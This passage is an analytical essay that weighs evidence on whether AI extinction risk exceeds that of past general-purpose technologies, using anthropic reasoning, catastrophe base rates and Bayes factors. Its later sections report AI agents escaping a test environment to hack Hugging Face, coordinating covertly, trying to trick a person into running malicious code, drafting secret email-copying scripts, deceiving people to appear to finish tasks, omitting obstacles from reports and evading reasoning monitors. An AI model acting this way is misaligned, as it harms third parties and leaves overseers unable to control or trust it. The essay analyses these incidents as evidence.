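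Defenders also argue that a poor reference class is better than none, because it limits what people may assume without evidence. The boldest version is in *red teaming existential risk from ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which claims that since the base rate of human extinction is zero, any estimate of the risk from technology should start from zero. Taken literally, this can't work, because zero multiplied by any Bayes factor is still zero, so no evidence could raise the estimate, even evidence that the catastrophe was under way.

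*Epistemics (Part 10)*, a 2025 post on the blog Reflective Altruism, makes a more careful version of this argument. It criticizes the habit of giving an implausible claim a probability of, say, 1 percent without much new evidence, and then pointing out that even 1 percent of an enormous loss is enormous. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the claim is implausible. People who fear AI don't find it implausible that something more intelligent than us could displace us, and they can reasonably say that it's unfair for a critic to put the whole burden of proof on them.

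But if AI is in a class of its own, that class contains no past cases, so the rule of succession gives its starting figure of 50 percent and the upper bound is 100 percent. Neither figure is evidence, so someone who says that AI is unprecedented can't treat either a high or a low estimate as the default.

The safeguards that people developed for earlier technologies could still be of some help with AI. But people improved those safeguards by finding the gaps after a safeguard failed, and none of the earlier technologies searched for gaps itself, as an AI might.

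## Whether having survived counts as evidence of low risk

Even if the 24 technologies are a fair comparison for AI, anyone who counts the human extinctions they caused will find zero, whether the technologies were safe or deadly. If one of them had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count. This effect is called *observation selection*. If it makes the record worthless as evidence, it also makes the 12 and 4 percent figures worthless.

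### Two thousand worlds

Imagine 2,000 worlds like ours. In 1,000 of them, each general-purpose technology carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, and in the other 1,000 the risk is 1 percent. After 24 technologies, people survive in about 80 of the high-risk worlds and 786 of the low-risk ones.

A woman in one of these surviving worlds doesn't know which kind she lives in. If she treats herself as a random survivor, the probability that her world is low-risk is 786/866, or 91 percent. Her estimate of the risk from the next technology then falls from 5.5 percent, the average for the two kinds of world, to 1.8 percent.

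But she might object that she could never have found herself in a world where humanity had gone extinct. Both kinds of world have survivors, and every survivor sees 24 technologies and no extinctions. If she takes her own existence for granted under either hypothesis, she was certain to see no extinctions. The Bayes factor is then 1, so she stays at 50 percent and 5.5 percent.

The two answers differ over whether her existence is evidence of low risk. She gets 91 percent if she treats it as a matter of chance that her world still has people in it, and as more likely if the risk is low. She gets 50 percent if she sets that fact aside before weighing anything else. The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas defends the reasoning behind the 91 percent answer in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The 50 percent answer follows from what *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom,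 says about events that nobody survives.

People who follow Thomas in the 80 lucky high-risk worlds will be confident and wrong. That alone is not an objection to his view. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that ordinary Bayesian inference never guarantees a good answer for every possible set of data. Misleading data are usually hypothetical, but in problems like this one somebody may really be looking at them.

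### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković and colleagues were mainly interested in natural disasters. In their example, each million years brings a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, and 5 of the other 50 survive theirs. Of the 55 worlds with survivors, only 5, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The real chance of an eruption, 50 percent, is 5.5 times as high.

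The deadlier the event, the more estimates based on history understate its risk, because no one survives to observe the worst disasters. "Anthropic Shadow", named after its term for these unseen disasters, concludes that "we should have no confidence" in such estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. Extinction caused by a technology is such an event by definition.

Ćirković and colleagues used this to attack a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had noted that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with more energy than any laboratory can produce, and that both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this should not reassure anyone, since no one could have observed the alternative.

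Max Tegmark and Bostrom had already gone further in *Nature* in 2005, arguing that if intelligent life needs 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long doesn't rule out that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years. At that rate, the Earth would have had to escape about 4.6 million sterilisations in a row.

### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Thomas accepts the arithmetic of the volcano example but denies that survivors should multiply what they see by 5.5. He argues that long survival is itself evidence of a low rate, and that this cancels out the bias the multiplication is meant to correct.

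Suppose the survivors find two eruptions in the past 22 periods, a rate of one in eleven. The correction would put the true chance at 50 percent. But this record is about 5,000 times more probable if the chance is one in eleven than if it is 50 percent, because a world with a 50 percent chance of an eruption in every period would almost never have only two in 22 periods. The deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect the comparison, since humanity is equally likely to survive two eruptions whatever the chance of an eruption is.

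Belief in the anthropic shadow often rests on an analogy with fishing. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so catching only fish longer than six inches is no evidence about whether the pond has smaller ones. Thomas replies that it depends on why the net has such large holes. If someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish there, the holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either version. Her beliefs should depend on the evidence she has, and that evidence carries the same weight whether or not she could have had different evidence.

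His main argument involves two observers, Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. If a technology had killed everyone on Earth, Jill could have observed it. After seeing 24 technologies without an extinction, she should clearly think them less dangerous than before. Jack can know the same facts. He also knows that he is Jack rather than Jill, but it is hard to see how that could be evidence about the risk from steam engines. So he should agree with her, which means 91 percent in the example of the 2,000 worlds.

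### Replies to Thomas

Toby Crisford had reached a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), though he worried that he must be missing something because so many clever people accepted the idea. Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper in a forum post of the same name, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and several readers then tried to defend the anthropic shadow.

One of them, Will Howard, described a game in which Jack repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and dies if it is red. After some number of rounds, he must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent risk of death. Any Jack who gets this far has seen only green balls. Howard thought Jack should therefore ignore them, because otherwise he would choose to draw again however many red balls the jar held. He then wrote a simulation, found that learning from the green balls gave the best results, and withdrew the objection.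 He had missed that more Jacks survive to the final choice when the jar has few red balls.

A more lasting reply depends on the possibility that many inhabited worlds exist, and involves two rival rules for reasoning about one's place among observers. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, a person should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, called their reference class. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they should also consider a hypothesis more likely if it implies more observers in their position.

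Trammell, another reader, showed that if there is only one planet and its history stops at the present, survivors who follow either rule would lower their estimate of the risk by the same amount as Jill would. Lukas Finnveden replied that the rules can give different results if there are several planets.

With one change, the example of the 2,000 worlds can show how much this question matters. Suppose a coin toss decided whether all the worlds are high-risk or all are low-risk. Suppose also that the same number of people live in each stage between technologies, and that we count everyone up to and including those alive after the 24th.

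| Worlds | Rule | Probability that the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| One | Either rule, counting everyone who has lived | 91% |
| 1,000 | Self-indication | 91% |
| 1,000 | Self-sampling among everyone who has lived | 80% |
| 1,000 | Self-sampling among people after the 24th technology only | 50% |

With many worlds, people get the 50 percent answer again only if they compare themselves just with those at exactly their own stage of history, leaving out everyone who lived earlier. Finnveden called that kind of reference class "pretty wild", and Trammell didn't think anyone had argued for it. Scott Alexander was more tolerant because he thought every theory in this area has strange consequences. Trammell attributed the remaining disagreement between the two rules to the doomsday argument, a separate puzzle in which people infer from their place in history that humanity may not last long.

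Thomas avoids choosing between the rules. He thinks people in ordinary situations should match their beliefs to known chances, and he sees no reason why this should depend on what someone should think if she had no idea who or where she was. Readers who think this needs more argument can still reject the claim that survival is worthless as evidence, because that claim depends on using the narrowest reference class in the table.

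### What humanity's age shows about natural risks

The same dispute arises over the much longer record of human survival. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how high the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were above 1 in 14,000, our species would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting this long. If it were above 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been below 10 percent. Using the two million years of the genus *Homo* instead lowers the 1 in 87,000 bound to 1 in 870,000.

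These are upper bounds, like the 12 percent for technologies. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.1 percent per century, more than ten times Ord's estimate for natural risks.

To test for observation selection, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record. They tried four models of when this step happens. If it is a single chance event, the bounds on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, even if the event would normally take billions of years. This is because the few species that became observers despite a high extinction rate would have done so unusually early, and would look back on a past much shorter than 200,000 years.

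The test fails if becoming an observer takes a fixed time. If it always takes 195,000 years, every observer's species must have survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 of our 200,000 years are evidence of low risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Modern behaviour such as making art became widespread in Europe about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of it in Africa from 164,000 years ago, so the timing was hardly fixed.

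They also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival. Other mammals and other human species have died out at rates consistent with the bounds. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, is sometimes described as a near miss for humanity. If we had survived it only by extraordinary luck, one might expect great ape populations to have collapsed at that time, but most show no such collapse.

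Thomas thinks this correction was unnecessary. The four models take it as given that observers arose and use only humanity's age as evidence, but humans lasting long enough to become observers is also evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes it, he gets the original bounds back. His disagreement with Snyder-Beattie and colleagues is therefore about method and hardly affects the numbers.

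The point about early observers also applies to technology. If general-purpose technologies were very dangerous, most people who ever counted them would do so early, when only a few had been invented. An economist in 1900 could have listed 16. Even if surviving those 16 is not evidence of low risk, surviving the eight since 1900 is, and it alone raises the probability of the low-risk hypothesis from 50 to 68 percent.

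Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons and AI. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. If just one in a thousand nuclear wars would end humanity, his estimate implies that the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the highest of these bounds.

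There is also no equivalent of the fossil record for technology. Biologists can compare our survival with that of thousands of other species to judge how lucky we have been, but we know of no other species that has invented technologies like the steam engine.

### Catastrophes that leave witnesses

Observation selection matters much less for disasters that kill only some people. If the printing press had killed a tenth of humanity, historians would know about it. People can therefore partly avoid the problem by counting smaller catastrophes and asking what they imply about larger ones.

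In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour to count events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade. He found 11 since 1500, which implies about a 2 percent chance of one each year. An earlier draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists them all: six famines, three epidemics and two wars. The worst was the Second World War, which killed 3.1 percent of the people then alive. Some events before 1500 were deadlier, above all the Black Death, which killed 27 percent. Older records are patchy, so the true rate may be higher.

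Steinhardt concludes that the presence of technology alone can't move a forecast far above the base rate, because people have invented many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of this size. Zero such catastrophes among the 24 general-purpose technologies again gives an upper bound of about 12 percent per technology. This time the bound is for an event that survivors could have recorded, so someone who rejects Thomas's argument can still accept the bound.

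However, the count of zero catastrophes depends on which ones we attribute to technology. Steinhardt classes the Second World War as a war, though its armies relied on airplanes and mass production. The smallpox that devastated Mexico in 1520 counts as an epidemic, though it crossed the Atlantic by ship. If we attribute one catastrophe each to the airplane and the three-masted ship, the count is two in 24, and the rule of succession gives the next technology an 11.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 3.8 percent.

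He doesn't regard AI as just another technology, either. He looks for what past catastrophes have in common, such as organisms that copy themselves and groups of people who coordinate to gain power. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly, and they might also coordinate and seek power.

Extrapolating from these disasters to extinction is harder. In Steinhardt's data, events that kill ten times as large a share of humanity are about ten times as rare, so an event that kills 10 percent should happen about once in 500 years. Extending the pattern to 100 percent, which he does not do, gives one extinction every 5,000 years. That rate implies about 40 extinctions in the 200,000 years humanity has survived, so the pattern must stop holding at some death rate above the Black Death's.

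According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, a catastrophe that caused human extinction would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. Famines and wars usually ease long before they could do this much harm.

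The absence of smaller catastrophes is therefore reassuring about dangers that grow in stages. Some pessimists fear that AI will be different, and that a system will behave well while people can still switch it off, then turn on them only when it is strong enough to win. A danger of that kind could kill everyone without first killing 1 percent, so the lack of smaller disasters would be little evidence against it.

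## How strong the evidence that AI is different would have to be

After 24 technologies without human extinction, the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/26 that the next one will cause it, or odds of 1 to 25. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts from those odds needs evidence about AI with a Bayes factor of 25 to reach a 50 percent risk. Such evidence would be 25 times more probable if AI will cause extinction than if it won't.

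### From 1 in 26 to other estimates

The table gives the factor needed to reach each of several estimates. The last two columns start from the lower figures that other priors give for the same 24 survivals. The Jeffreys prior gives 2 percent, and the prior that puts a 50 percent chance on zero risk gives 0.15 percent.

| Final estimate | Factor, starting from 3.8% | Factor, starting from 2% | Factor, starting from 0.15% |
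|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 5.4 | 75 |
| 50% | 25 | 49 | 675 |
| 90% | 225 | 441 | 6,075 |
| 99% | 2,475 | 4,851 | 66,825 |

A fairly good medical test provides a factor of 25. Suppose 100 of 2,600 patients have a disease, so each patient's chance of having it is 1 in 26. The test flags 75 of the 100 who are ill and 3 percent of the 2,500 who are healthy, which is another 75 people. Half of the flagged patients are therefore ill, so a positive result raises a patient's chance of having the disease from 1 in 26 to 1 in 2.

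Raising the estimate for AI to 50 percent takes a factor of 25, which means finding something that would have had at most a 4 percent chance of appearing if AI were not going to kill everyone. Raising it to 90 percent takes something with at most a 0.4 percent chance. Weaker findings can also be enough together. Five independent ones, each twice as probable if AI is fatal, give a factor of 32. An estimate of 50 percent is therefore not absurdly far from what the record implies, though truly independent evidence is hard to find.

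Estimates below 3.8 percent also need evidence. Going from 3.8 to 1 percent takes evidence that is four times as probable if AI is harmless as if it is not, and reaching the superforecasters' 0.38 percent takes evidence about ten times as probable. Reaching one in a million would take a factor of 40,000, far more than a pessimist needs to reach 99 percent.

The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. If two people agree that everything known about AI multiplies the odds of extinction by 25, the one who started at about 4 percent would end at about 50 percent, while the one who started at 0.15 percent would end below 4 percent.

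### A weighted mixture

Most evidence about AI doesn't bear directly on whether it will kill everyone. It bears on whether AI resembles the technologies on the list, and a second calculation treats that as a separate question. Let *w* be the probability that AI belongs with the listed technologies and so carries their 3.8 percent risk, and let *q* be the risk if it doesn't. The total risk is

*w* × 3.8% + (1 − *w*) × *q*

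Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that AI belongs on the list, but thinks the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it doesn't. Their overall estimate of the risk is 3.5 + 5, or 8.5 percent. If they are only 50 percent sure that AI belongs there, their estimate is 1.9 + 25, or 27 percent.

| Probability that AI belongs with the listed technologies (*w*) | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
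| 99% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 27% | 47% |
| 10% | 9.4% | 45% | 81% |

The 24 cases affect these totals only through the 3.8 percent estimate for the class. If humanity had survived 240 such technologies instead, that estimate would fall to 0.4 percent, but the man's 8.5 percent would fall only to 5.4, and his 27 percent to 25. Lowering *q* from 50 to 10 percent would cut the 27 percent to 7. Once people give AI a substantial chance of being different, their answer depends almost entirely on *w* and *q*, which they can't get from the record of past technologies.

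Under the formula, anyone who is 90 percent sure that AI belongs on the list can't put the total risk of extinction above 13.5 percent, even if they are certain that AI would kill everyone if it were different. To reach 90 percent, a pessimist has to be about 90 percent sure that AI is different and certain that the difference would be fatal. If she is less than certain that it would be fatal, she has to be more than 90 percent sure that AI is different.

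Evidence that AI is different lowers *w* by the same rule as before. When *w* is 90 percent, the odds that AI is different are 1 to 9. Evidence that multiplies those odds by 9 makes them even and raises the man's total from 8.5 to 27 percent. However strong such evidence is, it cannot raise the total above *q*.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

The most striking evidence that AI is different comes from AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, investigated. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's findings that about 1,200 agents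 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices and mostly covers one week. It leaves out the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Other tests have produced similar behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that Britain's AI Security Institute found agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but not run, scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

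These incidents may not justify an enormous factor, even though no printing press ever did anything similar. The factor depends on how probable the incidents would be if AI's extinction risk were ordinary, and they might be quite probable. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI blamed the July attack on unusual test conditions, the model's persistence and the way the agents interacted. An agent that keeps trying everything until it finishes its task may well break rules without being any more likely than electricity to end humanity. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* treats the attack as a lapse in how a company managed its systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, sees it as an early case of people losing control of AI and thinks the next could happen in financial markets.

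The agents' goals matter more than how many rules they broke. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable models inside four AI companies in early 2026. It says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The July attack came after that study but fits the same pattern, since the agents were trying to get past a hacking evaluation.

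Most accounts of how AI could kill everyone require a system that seeks power. An agent that gathered money or computing capacity for its own later use, when no task required it, would therefore be much stronger evidence than the July attack. If such an event had a 30 percent chance of occurring if AI is different and a 1 percent chance otherwise, observing it would multiply the odds that AI is different by 30.

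A worried assessor might say that the incidents so far were 80 percent likely if AI is different and 20 percent likely if it isn't, a factor of 4. A sceptic might say 90 and 60 percent, a factor of 1.5. Better data could narrow the gap between them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, to learn what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them.

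### AI that speeds up AI research

Pessimists also point to AI's growing role in building its successors. By Anthropic's own account in September 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

From mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and it published the results on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth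 in computing power didn't explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of it.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations. The 80 percent figure is very uncertain, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. METR considered staff claims of working up to 12 times faster very weak evidence. It saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about obstacles several times during the study.

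People still do the most important work in AI development. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Later in November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach "High" on the company's own scale for AI self-improvement.

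Earlier general-purpose technologies also helped to produce better versions of themselves. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, and steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. A doubling in the rate of progress is therefore quite possible even if AI is like the other technologies on the list. It would be stronger evidence that AI is different if the improvement no longer needed people at all, because that hasn't happened with any of the 24 technologies. A worried assessor might give the present evidence a factor of 2, and a sceptic might give it 1.2.

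Faster research also raises *q*, the risk if AI does turn out to be different, because people will have less time to notice and fix what is going wrong. Someone can therefore accept the sceptic's 1.2 and still be more worried after reading METR's report.

### Evidence that AI resembles earlier technologies

AI developers have held back products that misbehaved, as makers of other dangerous machines have. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted. It also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 security incidents, and OpenAI replied that every large developer faces such risks.

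This looks like the history of steamboats and mines, where accidents led to lawsuits and rules. A sceptic might give it a factor of 0.7, because a technology that people stop and correct is more likely to be a normal one. But the replacement model arrived within two months and was not clearly better behaved. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. A pessimist would expect companies to pause over dangerous systems and then carry on, so her factor would be about 1.

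Companies' own risk ratings are mostly low. In a 2025 report, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Outside reviewers have found the quality of such reports uneven. In March, METR (2026) judged that a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, generally presented its evidence clearly. In a second review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a small survey of its own staff. METR also thought that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast development was accelerating.

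These ratings would be low in either world, because they concern models already in use, which nearly all pessimists agree can't kill everyone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says this could lead the company to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour in real use. In one study, which OpenAI found somewhat reassuring, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Even so, good ratings deserve a factor only slightly below 1, perhaps 0.9 for a sceptic.

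Slow adoption by firms has been a large part of the case that AI is a normal technology. All major American banks now use AI agents, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), but after the July attack several restricted which systems the agents can reach and how long they can work. One source told Reuters that the attack had made the banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of caution.

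But the attack took place inside a developer's tests, before any customer could have adopted the system. The models behind the speed-up at Anthropic are also unreleased. Slow adoption limits the harm that AI can do in banks and hospitals, but it gives little protection against a system that escapes from its developer. A sceptic might still assign a factor of 0.8, while a pessimist would leave her odds unchanged.

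Finally, there is apparently no recorded case of an AI system causing mass casualties. When computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic systems in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence was to blame. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* gives the explanations that emerged: a shortage of network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router. A sceptic who thinks a dangerous technology would have had a 20 percent chance of killing many people by now should multiply the odds that AI is that dangerous by 0.8. Pessimists who expect the danger to come from future systems would use about 0.95.

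### Why careful people assign different factors

The table collects the factors suggested above. They are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Worried assessor | Sceptical assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' unsanctioned actions | 4 | 1.5 |
| AI's part in AI research | 2 | 1.2 |
| Pauses and withheld releases | 1 | 0.7 |
| Low risk ratings | 1 | 0.9 |
| Slow adoption | 1 | 0.8 |
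| No mass-casualty event | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| **Combined** | **7.6** | **0.73** |

If both assessors start out 90 percent sure that AI belongs on the list, and both set *q* at 50 percent, they both start with a total risk of 8.5 percent. After reading the same news, the worried one finishes at 25 percent and the sceptic at 7 percent. If they also disagree about *q*, with the worried one setting it at 90 percent and the sceptic at 10 percent, they finish at 43 and 4 percent.

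Much of the disagreement arises because "AI is different" implies no particular prediction for 2026. One pessimist expects a run of small escapes before a large one, and the July attack confirms her view. Another expects a dangerous system to hide its intentions until it can win, so he treats both clumsy agents that leave 70,000 messages behind and a clean test result as weak evidence. Sceptics also differed, with some predicting that agents would cut corners and others that agents would hardly work at all.

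Expectations also explain some of the reactions to METR's November report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that many readers came to expect powerful AI sooner, but he barely changed his own view because he had already assumed this kind of acceleration. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the July attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A finding should change people's opinions less if they already expected it, so the size of the change is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

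Outsiders also can't see much of what the insiders saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment, and they can reasonably disagree.

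Some sceptics would add that people have raised alarms about many technologies and that most of these alarms proved exaggerated. This could be strong evidence, but judging how strong would require a full list of past predictions and outcomes. Such a list might show that forecasters err in every direction, since people have also wrongly predicted that inventions would be wonderful or would come to nothing.

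### Counting one feature several times

Factors can be multiplied only if each piece of evidence adds information once you know the others. Suppose a pessimist starts at odds of 1 to 25 and assigns a factor of 5 each to AI's pursuit of goals, the agents' escapes, and their deception. Together these multiply her odds by 125, to 5 to 1, or 83 percent. But all three may have the same cause, which is that developers train agents to finish tasks by almost any means. If so, she should use a single factor of 5 for all three, and her estimate should be 17 percent.

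This error is easy to make with a long list of incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that AI companies and outside researchers are now examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If each of the 80 incidents in the California lawsuit had a factor of 1.1, multiplying them would give a combined factor of about 2,000 and an estimate near 99 percent. But most of the incidents involve one company's agents, built by similar methods, and after the first few, we would expect the rest whether or not AI is different. Likewise, the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents counts as one incident.

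Expert opinion can also lead to double counting. When Russell cites the July attack as a loss of control, someone who has already counted the attack can't also give his alarm full weight. Similarly, someone who sets *w* at 50 percent because AI can act on its own can't then give full weight to the fact that the agents in July acted on their own and lower *w* again.

Sceptics can also make the mistake of counting related evidence as independent. Low risk ratings, slow adoption and the absence of mass casualties may all reflect present systems being too limited to do great harm. If so, all three could disappear together as the systems improve. Halving the odds once for each observation lowers the estimate from 3.8 to 0.5 percent, but halving them once for all three lowers it only to 2 percent.
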